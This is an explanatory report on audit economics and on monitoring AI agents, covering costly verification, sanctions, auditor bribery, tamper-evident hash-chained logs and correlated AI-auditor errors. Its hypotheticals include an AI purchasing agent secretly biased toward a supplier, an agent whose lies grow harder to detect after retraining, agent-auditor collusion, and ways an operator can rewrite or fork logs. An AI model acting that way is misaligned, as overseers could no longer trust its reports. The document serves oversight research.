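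Take a firm whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a manager who has an even chance of having learned it. Investors price a silent manager's firm at $t$, the average value of all firms with silent managers. A manager who knows the value speaks up only if it is above $t$. The silent group therefore contains all the uninformed managers, whose firms are worth 50 on average, and the informed ones with values below $t$, whose firms are worth $t/2$ on average. Weighting the two groups by size gives

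$$t=\frac{0.5\times 50+0.5\times\frac{t}{100}\times\frac{t}{2}}{0.5+0.5\times\frac{t}{100}},$$

which works out at about 41. A manager who knows that the firm is worth 30 keeps quiet and enjoys a price of 41. If investors were certain that the manager knew the value, $t$ would fall to zero and everyone would disclose.

The email with the rival's £10,000 offer, which the purchasing agent deleted, is an example. Suppose rivals send an unprompted quote for half of the company's orders, and half of those quotes undercut Firm X. The purchasing agent forwards the quotes that make Firm X look good and deletes the others. Out of 100 orders, the company sees 25 quotes. Of the other 75 orders, 50 had no quote and 25 had one that she deleted. If the company punished her every time it saw no quote, it would therefore be wrong two times out of three.

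If rivals sent quotes for 90% of orders, about four in five orders with no rival quote on file would have had one deleted. The company can raise that share by making sure it knows when evidence exists, for example by having rivals send quotes to a mailbox the purchasing agent can't edit. The medieval Exchequer had this advantage when it collected fixed rents.

An employee's silence is weaker evidence about kickbacks than about quotes, because most employees have no kickbacks to disclose. In the group with 1,000 purchasing agents, 20 of whom take kickbacks, all 1,000 would say nothing if nobody asked, so the chance that a silent agent takes kickbacks is still 2%.

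If Firm X pays the operator instead, an AI agent could disclose everything it has and the company would still not learn of the payments.

### Checking only some of the reports

When an agent's silence reveals nothing, the principal has to ask for a report and sometimes pay to check it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) presents the standard model. One person has an uncertain income that the other can see only if someone pays for verification. They agree beforehand how much the first will hand over and when to verify the income.

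Without a check, the payment has to be a fixed sum, because the person who can see the income would otherwise always claim whatever led to the smallest payment. A check is needed only when that person claims to be unable to pay the full amount, and Townsend shows that under certain further assumptions the checks fall on low incomes. The sheriffs' fixed rents worked like this, and so does ordinary debt, where a lender collects a fixed repayment and inspects the borrower's books only after a default.

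Townsend then found that random checks can do better than his own fixed rule, and he called this a major criticism of it. Suppose a café owner lives abroad and only the manager knows whether the café made £100,000 or £40,000 this year. They agree that the manager will send £80,000 after a good year and £20,000 after a bad one. A manager who honestly reports a good year keeps £20,000. If he falsely reports a bad year, he keeps £80,000, unless the owner sends an auditor, in which case he must hand over everything. If the owner audits a share $a$ of the bad-year reports, a manager who lies keeps $(1-a)\times £80{,}000$ on average. That is no more than £20,000 once $a$ reaches 0.75, so the owner can leave a quarter of the bad-year reports unchecked. Good-year reports need no audit, because nobody would falsely claim to owe more.

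The company that buys from Firm X should likewise spend its audit money on checking reports that would save the purchasing agent money if they were false, such as "£12,000 was the best price available" or a "no" in the conflict-of-interest field. A "yes" in that field needs much less checking.

Townsend's model simplifies auditing by assuming that a check always reveals the truth and that both parties know the probability of each income. It also has no separate auditor who could make a mistake or take a bribe. A more realistic calculation must include the chance that the audit fails, as it would if the auditor only matched Firm X's invoices to payments.

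### How large does the sanction have to be?

Let $p$ be the probability that an auditor examines the purchasing agent this year, and $d$ the detection rate, here the probability that the audit exposes her if she is guilty. Let $S$ be everything she then loses, including the money she has to give back, and $g$ her gain from the scheme. She gets $g$ for certain and loses $S$ with probability $pd$, so her average profit is $g-pdS$. Misconduct doesn't pay if

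$$pdS\ge g.$$

If the gain is £20,000, the chance of an audit is one in five, and an audit detects misconduct half the time, then $pd$ is 0.1 and $S$ must be at least £200,000.

The company may not be able to impose a sanction of ten times the gain. Suppose her savings, job and reputation are together worth £80,000 to her. Then $pd$ has to be at least 0.25. With audits this rare, even a perfect auditor would raise it only to 0.2, so the company would have to audit more often.

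More frequent audits don't help if $d$ is zero. Software that reads every log entry has a $p$ of 1, but its $d$ is close to zero for Firm X because the log omits the facts that matter. An auditor who visits one year in five and phones a rival for a quote may be much more likely to catch the firm. In this model, an annual audit and a continuous log differ only in the product $pd$.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start from Gary Becker's argument that a government can save money by raising the fine and checking fewer people, because the expected penalty stays the same. In their basic model, the best fine is therefore the largest one the offender can pay. They assume that offenders care only about the average outcome, that fines cost society nothing to impose, and that examinations are always accurate. (They also accept some harmful acts,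 if the benefit to the offender is large enough. A company would presumably rather have no kickbacks at all.)

Their treatment of mistaken examinations shows one drawback of this approach. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest purchasing agent with probability $f$, an honest agent faces an expected penalty of $pfS$, so the condition becomes $p(d-f)S\ge g$. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the sanction for a £20,000 kickback rises to about £222,000, and every honest agent loses an average of about £2,200 a year.

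### When a guilty person confesses

Now suppose the purchasing agent has already taken the money, and the company offers a smaller sanction, $r$, to anyone who confesses before an audit. If she confesses, she loses $r$ for certain. If she keeps quiet, she loses $pdS$ on average. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that she will confess if

$$r\le pdS.$$

With the numbers above, $pdS$ is £20,000. An offer to let her repay the £20,000 with no further penalty would be just enough to get her to report, since Kaplow and Shavell assume that people who are indifferent tell the truth. Someone who dislikes risk would pay a bit more to avoid the uncertainty.

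The company mustn't set the penalty for confessing, $r$, too low. If it were only £5,000, she could take £20,000 from Firm X, confess and keep £15,000. Setting $r$ equal to $pdS$ avoids this, because misconduct then costs the same on average as it would with no offer of leniency, and the guilty still confess.

Suppose that 20 of the group's 1,000 purchasing agents take kickbacks because they gain more than this £20,000. Auditing a fifth of the agents, with a detection rate of one half, would expose about two of the 20. If confession costs £20,000, all 20 should come forward. Kaplow and Shavell emphasise the saving in enforcement costs, but here it is small, since the auditors examine 196 people instead of 200. The information is worth much more, because the group learns about 18 kickback schemes it would otherwise have missed.

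All this depends on the audits. If $p$ or $d$ is zero, so is $pdS$, and an agent would confess only if confessing carried no penalty. A conflict-of-interest question in a log is therefore useful only to the extent that an outside check backs it up. If the log is the only check, the purchasing agent risks no penalty by typing "no".

The threat of audits is hard to maintain when it succeeds. If the model works perfectly, all the guilty confess and the auditors examine only innocent people. Kaplow and Shavell note that anyone the auditors then punish for a false report is innocent. Audits that never find a real kickback will look like waste to a finance director, but if she cancels them and the staff find out, the confessions will stop.

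A version of the model with offences of varying severity leads to the same conclusion as Townsend's about whom to check. People who report no wrongdoing are examined most, and those who admit the most harmful acts are not examined at all. The discount for confessing should also shrink as evidence builds up. If a company is investigating who stole £20,000, a confession on the first day saves it most of the work, but one made after investigators have found the bank transfer saves very little.

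Kaplow and Shavell offer several explanations for why real offenders often don't confess. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the risk or not know that what they did was wrong. Some people also know that they are especially hard to catch. This last group matters most for hidden conflicts of interest. A purchasing agent whose husband has a different surname and holds Firm X through a friend may put her chance of being caught at 5% instead of 50%. She then expects to lose £2,000 by keeping quiet, so she won't pay £20,000 to confess. The offer therefore attracts people whom an audit would probably have caught, rather than those who have hidden their interest well.

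### Bribing the auditor

The models so far assume that the auditor reports whatever she finds. Jean Tirole dropped this assumption in 1986, in the first model of bribery with three parties: a principal, a supervisor who monitors for the principal, and the person being supervised. A supervisor who finds damaging evidence can take a bribe from that person to hide it. To prevent this, the principal has to pay her at least as much for reporting the evidence as she would get from the bribe.

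In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) model shareholders who rely on an auditor's report because the manager knows more than they do. They find that an auditor is useful only if the auditor has good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But raising the manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager is willing to pay the auditor. Maximum deterrence is therefore not the best policy for shareholders, even if punishments could be unlimited and audits were free. This is a serious problem for Becker's proposal to save money by combining large fines with few checks.

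Suppose an internal auditor finds bank statements showing that the purchasing agent took a £20,000 kickback. The agent faces a £200,000 sanction and would pay the auditor anything up to that amount to suppress the evidence. With no other safeguard, the company would need to offer the auditor a £200,000 reward to expose the kickback. It could fund the reward from the sanction if the sanction is a fine that the company collects, but not if most of the sanction is prison and a ruined career.

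Rewards can also be wasted on honest auditors, who would have refused bribes anyway. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to pay both kinds for refusing bribes. Tolerating some bribery avoids that expense but weakens deterrence, and which is better depends on the circumstances.

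In their 1993 paper, Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but can collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. A little algebra shows why a company might want both. Suppose an external auditor re-examines a share $e$ of the internal auditor's cases and always finds any evidence that she suppressed. The purchasing agent then gains only $(1-e)S$ on average from bribing the internal auditor, because the external auditor may expose her anyway. The internal auditor loses $L$ if she is exposed, or $eL$ on average. No bribe can suit them both if

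$$(1-e)S\le eL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad e\ge\frac{S}{S+L}.$$

If the purchasing agent stands to lose £200,000 and the internal auditor £300,000, the external auditor has to re-examine 40% of the cases. If the company doubles the purchasing agent's sanction, the share rises to about 57%. Raising the internal auditor's penalty would reduce the share.

The calculation no longer holds if the external auditor can also be bribed, because the other two could pool their money and offer him up to £500,000 to stay silent. Some economists have modelled auditors who can all collude. They have good reason to, since there is field evidence that auditors misreport when the firm they audit pays them.

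Many of these models also assume that evidence is "hard", meaning that an auditor can hide it but can't invent it. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* examines how restrictive this assumption is. A record of a transfer from Firm X is fairly hard evidence, while an auditor's opinion that Firm X's prices are "a bit high" is soft. An auditor who could earn a £200,000 reward for such an opinion might threaten honest purchasing agents with one.

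### Where an AI agent may not fit the models

All of these calculations assume that the actor responds predictably to sanctions. This is a reasonable first guess for a human employee, who may misjudge the odds but almost certainly prefers keeping £20,000 to losing £200,000. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose. If a fine imposes no loss on the software, $S$ is zero, and no amount of auditing will satisfy the deterrence condition.

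A company could instead threaten to switch the agent off or have its developer retrain the model. This threat is a sanction only if it changes the agent's behaviour, which can't be assumed in the way that a person's dislike of losing money can. The agent's response might also depend on the wording of its instructions or change with the next version of the model. Unless someone measures that response, neither condition has a value for $S$, and the economic models can't be used to predict whether the agent will behave or confess.

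Retraining also changes how the model behaves afterwards. A human offender, by contrast, weighs a sanction in advance, and its severity does not depend on what she learns from it. Retraining might make the model more honest, or it might make its next lie harder to detect. In the second case, $d$ falls each time the developer punishes a lie, but Kaplow and Shavell's model treats $d$ as fixed.

The disclosure models assume that the actor knows the relevant facts, cares what the principal concludes and expects the principal to be suspicious of silence. Unravelling gives an AI agent no reason to disclose if it doesn't consider how its silence will look, even when the evidence is easy to check. Its training or instructions may still lead it to disclose, but the principal is then relying on those rather than on Grossman's argument.

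An AI auditor also has no obvious use for a bribe from Firm X, which removes the usual motive for collusion. However, it could still share blind spots with the agent it examines.

The operator is a much better fit because it is a business with assets and can compare a fine with a profit. If it runs purchasing software for 500 companies and collects £20,000 a year from Firm X for each, it makes £10 million a year. But its risk of exposure may also be much higher than a single employee's. If each company independently had a 10% chance of catching the arrangement, at least one would almost certainly catch it.

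However, the audits may not be independent. If all 500 auditors read the same kind of transcript, and the payment appears in none of them, they will all miss it. If there is an even chance that their shared method can find the payment at all, the overall chance of exposure is still only one half when 100 of the companies conduct audits each year, and the sanction on the operator would have to be at least £20 million. One auditor with access to the operator's bank account would probably raise that chance more than another hundred with access to its logs.

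## Technical analyses of tamper-evident logs and auditor independence

An auditor with access to a log still needs some assurance that nobody has changed it. The purchasing agent who favours Firm X might alter her entries the week before an audit, and an operator could do the same with its software's transcripts. Cryptographers have a way to expose such changes with little computation, and several groups have recently applied it to AI agents. Researchers have also begun to model how much an auditor adds when it is itself an AI system, perhaps one closely related to the system it examines.

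### Building a tamper-evident log

The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a digest. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing one character produces a very different one. Most of these designs use SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for checking whether an AI agent has permission to act, uses a typical construction. If $e_i$ is the text of entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the digest of that entry is

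$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,i,\,e_i).$$

Each digest therefore depends on the previous digest and, through it, on every earlier entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the designer supplies a fixed starting value, such as the word "GENESIS" in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026).

Suppose the company's purchasing system logs three events from the Firm X case in this way. (The digests below are made up. Real ones have 64 characters.)

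| Entry | Text | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March: rival quotes £10,000 for the parts | GENESIS | 4c1a |
| 2 | 3 March: ordered the parts from Firm X for £12,000 | 4c1a | b7e2 |
| 3 | 20 March: paid Firm X £12,000 | b7e2 | 09d5 |

In June, the purchasing agent changes the quote in entry 1 to £13,000, which makes Firm X look cheap. A checking program recomputes the digest of entry 1 and gets e83f instead of 4c1a. If she overwrites the stored digest too, entry 2's digest no longer matches, because the system computed b7e2 from 4c1a. To hide the change, she has to recompute every digest through the end of the log. Someone with enough access can do that and make the log consistent again, but its last digest will have changed to something like 71bb.

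An outside witness who holds a copy of 09d5 can see that the two don't match without seeing the entries. With a copy of the latest digest, the witness can also detect that someone has cut the log short, which would otherwise be hard to notice because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, lets a checker compare both the latest digest and the number of entries with copies kept elsewhere. But its current release doesn't run an outside witness, so an administrator could still rewrite the whole log undetected.

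The protection also depends on when the witness receives the digest. If the purchasing system sends it every evening, the purchasing agent has only a few hours to alter an entry. If the company sends it only when the auditor arrives in December, she has had about nine months to alter an entry made in March.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these layers of protection on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed the change at every position except the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Adding a digest of each batch of 100 entries exposed that change too. They also tested ten forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log with the same beginning and could show them to different people. Each version is valid on its own, so the chain revealed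 none of the forks, but comparison with a published digest revealed all ten.

The researchers published their digests on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 actions, and their software added about 48 millionths of a second to each action. Since they chose the attacks and simulated the log, the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts. If the operator loses the log entries, the published digest proves that a log existed but can't restore it.

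A log's digest adds little if the operator also acts as the witness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log that stays within the operator's own domain, where outsiders still have to trust the operator. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) assumes that nobody trusts the party keeping the log. In their design, the log's value depends on independent auditors, who repeatedly challenge that party to prove that particular entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before.

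### What a valid chain can't reveal

Suppose the rival had emailed its quote to the purchasing agent, and she had deleted the email without logging it. Zhao proves, within a simple model, that signing and chaining can't help in such cases. Compare a version of March in which no rival sent a quote with one in which a rival did and she deleted it. The log contains the same entries in both versions, so the digests are the same and the witness's copy matches. Any test that uses only the log must therefore give the same result in both. Clearing her would be wrong in the second version and accusing her would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is that the log is inconclusive.

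A single breach can disprove a claim of good conduct, but to support the claim, an auditor needs a record that would have revealed any breach. For the purchasing agent, one such record is the mail server's list of incoming messages. Zhao's model assumes that the people who keep such records are accurate and outside the suspect's control.

Even a discrepancy between records may not show who is responsible. In one part of Zhao's hypothetical email case, the AI agent's signed and chained log lists three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway recorded four. The agent might have sent the fourth email, but so might a person using the same account.

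Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in records of an AI agent's work. A chained log written by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test is small, but its results for omissions match what the proof predicts.

If the purchasing agent falsely records "three quotes obtained, Firm X cheapest" on 3 March, the chain will preserve that entry as well as it would a true one. Crosby and Wallach promise protection only for events logged before the keeper of the log turned dishonest, and an agent who took kickbacks from her first order logged nothing before then. But the chain does stop her from changing her story. When an auditor telephones the two rivals and neither remembers giving a quote, she can't replace the entry with a more plausible one or claim that she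 never wrote it.

The chain also provides no evidence about facts outside the log, such as who owns Firm X. It is most useful when a log contains something its author would later like to remove, and a careful cheat avoids writing such things down. Chaining is therefore likely to be more useful for records that the purchasing agent doesn't write herself, such as an automatic register of every quote that reaches the company.

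### Grading the independence of an audit

According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the independence of an audit of an AI agent depends on the quality of the log, who controls the auditor, and how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits. They grade each factor from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent or its operator reviews itself | Same model family, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
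| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs the provider can rewrite |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed log with an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI components, a separate route to the data, and fixed-rule checks | Attested records |

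In attestation, a computer chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the exact code and settings, which an auditor can compare with a published version. An outside witness can show only that a record has not changed since the witness received its digest, while attestation also guards against an operator who fabricates the record beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest routing an agent's actions through an attested gateway, which would make it harder, though not impossible, for an action to go unrecorded.

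If the attested settings of the rented purchasing software include the system prompt, attestation could reveal a secret instruction to prefer Firm X, but not the payments behind it. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that attestation proves which code ran but doesn't prove that the code behaved properly.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness. A captured auditor will sign a false report, and an honest one can be misled by doctored records. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 3 for control, but if she uses the same AI model as the agent under audit and relies on the agent's own account, the audit gets a 0 overall. If a vendor won't disclose its components, the shared-technology grade can't exceed 1.

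Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade has drawbacks. Comparing the grades takes some judgement, because a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence don't measure the same thing. The lowest grade also hides large differences between audits. In the paper's model, audits with an overall grade of 1 detect anywhere from none to 51.6% of faults in their worst category. Averaging the grades would be worse, since it overstates protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. The paper therefore recommends that audit reports publish all three grades.

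Coverage is not a step on the evidence scale, because adding it as a fourth step would wrongly suggest that more protection against tampering brings more coverage. Instead, each important record carries a separate declaration of what population it came from, whether the observation finished, and what it left out and why. For Firm X, the declaration might read "all payments to suppliers this year, complete, excluding supplier ownership and rival prices". An auditor who read that would at least know to look up the ownership and prices.

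### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. They also cite a more recent study in which nine AI models from seven families judged written answers. It found that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

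If any two of $n$ auditors have errors with correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent auditors. Nine judges worth two votes implies a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, even a very large panel is worth no more than two.

Suppose a company's purchasing records contain 1,000 faults. An AI agent checks the records and misses each fault with probability 0.10, so it misses 100. The company's internal audit team then runs a second AI agent from the same model family, which also misses 100 of the 1,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first. Both agents therefore miss the same 90 faults. Each also misses ten of the other 910 independently, so the expected number of those that both miss is about $10\times 10/910\approx 0.11$.

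The second agent thus misses about 90.1 of the 100 faults that got past the first one and catches 9.9 of them. The authors further assume that an internal team reports a fault it knows about with probability 0.6, which leaves

$$0.6\times 9.9\%\approx 5.9\%.$$

With fully independent errors, the second agent would have caught 90 of the 100.

The paper then compares different audits of such a purchasing system across four kinds of fault: misleading text in a supplier's document, a duplicate invoice, an operator's later change to the log, and collusion between the AI agent and its AI auditor. The percentages below are the chances, under the model, that an audit finds and reports a fault the first agent missed.

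| Audit | Misleading document | Duplicate invoice | Altered log | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed log | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different technology, attested records | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

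In the last audit, only 5% of misses are assumed to have a shared cause, and an outside firm is assumed to report 90% of what it finds. The second AI system catches 85.9% of the misleading documents, and incomplete reporting reduces that to 77.3%. A fixed-rule program catches every duplicate invoice and the attested records expose every altered log, so only incomplete reporting lowers those rates. On these numbers, a company would gain more by giving its internal team different technology and attested records than by hiring an outside firm that uses the same model as the agent under audit.

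These percentages were calculated from chosen inputs, not measured, and the paper states that the results "should not be quoted as expected detection rates for any real system". The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible values for the shared causes and the reporting probability. The 77.3% figure falls to 45.8% if AI systems from different vendors share as many errors as the panel of judges did. The two zeros come from an assumption that the auditor cannot detect those faults when the provider can rewrite the logs. A large gap between the first and last audits remains in every variant tested, but it is also a calculated result rather than a measured one.

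The model also leaves out false alarms, and the human team does nothing in it except pass on what the AI auditor finds, so the 5.9% isn't an estimate for an internal audit department that runs its own tests. (A later section covers experiments with real AI auditors.)

It is also uncertain whether adding more auditors of the same kind would help. In the paper's model it barely does, because every auditor misses the 90 faults with a shared cause. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the judging data fit another explanation equally well, in which some faults are harder to spot than others and a big enough panel would catch nearly all of them. With the error correlation from the judging study, nine auditors would miss 4.6% of all faults under the first explanation and 0.9% under the second. Both explanations give the same miss rate for pairs of auditors, so researchers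 would need to test panels of three or more to tell them apart.

The four faults do not include kickbacks, and even the best audit in the table would probably miss Firm X's kickback unless someone also checked the company register or a competitor's price.

### What a usable record needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five things an auditor needs from an AI agent's records. The records must include the actions that matter and describe them in enough detail to reconstruct them. A log with ten entries reading "called the payment system" covers all ten Firm X payments, but is nearly useless without the payee and the amount. The records must also preserve the context, such as a manager's refusal of the first order before a colleague approved the second. An auditor must be able to trace responsibility from the program that made the payment back to whoever gave the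 instruction, and must be able to trust that nobody has altered the records.

Finally, the record must contain the facts that the company's rules depend on. If a rule forbids buyers to order from a relative's firm and the record doesn't identify suppliers' owners, an auditor can't determine from it whether the purchasing agent complied. Nian and colleagues would have the auditor return "undecidable" in such a case, which is more honest than a clean report and lets the company learn which fact is missing.

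They grade protection against tampering from 0 for no protection, through append-only and chained logs, to 3 for signed logs. This scale is less strict than Ghanem and Al-Bander's, where a log needs an outside witness to score at least 2. In Zhao's email case, the log is both chained and signed, but without a witness its keeper could have rewritten it and signed it again.

The fields also affect how easily an auditor can find relevant entries. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a keyword search of a plain text log for a particular safety check returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct. A search of the structured log returned only the correct entry. Their format leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because of privacy and contractual limits, so a log in their format would include the order to Firm X but not the agent's stated reason for it.

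Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security warnings, 44% of them critical. They treat the warnings as indirect evidence that the projects aren't ready for audits, since a system that accepts unchecked input is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. But the count may be inflated, because when they ran a later version of the scanner on a different AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 warnings as likely false alarms.

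In the second set, a program that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed, chained record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action across 1,000 actions. An AI model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so this delay is a weak reason not to keep such records. The program also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The researchers tested only open-source software and haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a working system, so these figures show that good records are feasible, but not that they help auditors catch more misconduct.

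Their last experiment tested what an auditor can do when the logs are gone. The researchers hid statistical signals in the text that each of four to six cooperating AI agents produced, and could then attribute 82% to 87% of the word fragments to the right agent from the finished text alone. In a harder test, with all names removed, correct attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The technique might help an auditor work out which program recommended Firm X, but it can't recover a fact that left no trace in the text.

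## Field experiments on independent audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated their detection rates from assumptions about how auditors behave, but economists have also tested real auditors. In two large trials, one on factories in India and one on village roads in Indonesia, researchers decided by lottery who would face a stricter audit. They then sent engineers to measure the factories' pollution or dig into the roads. Neither trial was designed to find hidden conflicts of interest, but the researchers in Indonesia found something very similar.

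### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator an annual audit. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and report the readings. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors get work.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors presumably didn't take all the samples.

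The researchers and the regulator tried a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233 under new ones. The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each of the 233, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report contained. Engineers from independent colleges then arrived unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat readings, which the researchers call backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

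Near the end of the second year, the engineers also did unannounced backchecks at a sample of plants that were under the old rules, so both groups had independent measurements to compare with the auditors' reports.

| | Auditors reported within the legal limit | Backchecks found within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

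These shares follow from the paper's regression estimates. They count pollutant readings, not plants, because a plant can pass on one pollutant and fail on another. The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false passes.

Boiler dust readings suggest how auditors made up their figures. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants within the dust limit, while the backchecks found only 41% within it. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the backchecks. If this cluster had come from plants aiming to pass narrowly, it would have appeared in the backchecks too. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who never took a sample could not have known that a plant was clean, and a narrow pass was a safe result to report.

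Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. Comparing each firm with itself, they found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to fall within the limit under the new rules. The same firms reported differently when the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work.

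### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. Neither the change in air pollution nor the 2.7-percentage-point rise in the share of readings within the legal limit was large enough to distinguish from chance.

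The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so pollution could fall without many more readings meeting the limit. These plants had more reason to cut than those slightly over the limit, because an honest audit exposed them to harsher penalties. When the regulator took action over readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

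The size of this effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the highest readings shrinks the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. The researchers think the high readings are real, because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also well above average.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them. Random assignment, the flat fee and the backchecks began together, and the bonus applied to all participating auditors in the second year. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately.

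The parts also depend on one another. A flat fee does little if plants can choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment without backchecks would let an auditor collect the fee and invent the readings, or take a side payment from the plant. Backchecks alone would leave an auditor under pressure from both the engineers who check her readings and the client who decides whether to rehire her.

When the bonus began at the start of the year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, but not at the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own, though the estimate assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improved reporting. Once the engineers started visiting plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately at those plants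 if one of their clients had recently been checked.

A company that copied only the random assignment therefore couldn't assume it would get the same result as Gujarat. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the regulator changed its system on 23 January 2015 so that auditors in Gujarat would be "randomly assigned to industrial plants and have their work double-checked for accuracy". 3ie doesn't mention the central fund or the bonus.

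### Paying the monitor by another route

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results cover only two years and that the engineers doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors. A more recent study from China suggests how an independent monitor can become less independent over time.

China judges city leaders partly on air quality, and until 2016 city governments ran the stations that measured it. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The central government responded by hiring six private firms to run the stations. It selected them by national tender, spread each firm's work across several provinces, and covered the operating costs itself.

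*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities began giving these firms other business. The probability that a city had awarded a separate contract to the firm running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, the pollution reported by that firm's stations fell, but satellite measurements of the same air didn't. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with factories further away.

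The researchers found that contracts rose in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, but found no effect where the leader was too old. They roughly estimate that collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in cities that made such deals.

Cities chose when to sign the contracts, so this wasn't a randomised trial. Satellite measurements are also much less precise than ground measurements. Still, it is hard to find an innocent reason why the air would improve only at the stations, and only after the city became the operator's customer.

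Fisman and colleagues found this conflict of interest in a national procurement database, an outside record of what each city had bought and from whom. The central government's own contract with the monitoring firm would not have revealed it. Since 2024, the public has been able to see only the most recent three years of contracts in the database, so anyone repeating the search today would have far fewer contracts to search.

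Firm X could choose the auditor itself, pay a fixed fee and keep the purchasing agent out of the decision. It would also need to check whether the auditor sells anything else to the purchasing agent's department, since a future consulting contract could act as a bribe.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

The Indonesian trial tested more frequent audits instead of a new way of hiring auditors. In 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, under a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about 80 million rupiah ($8,800), more than its annual budget. Local people ran the project and wrote its accounts.

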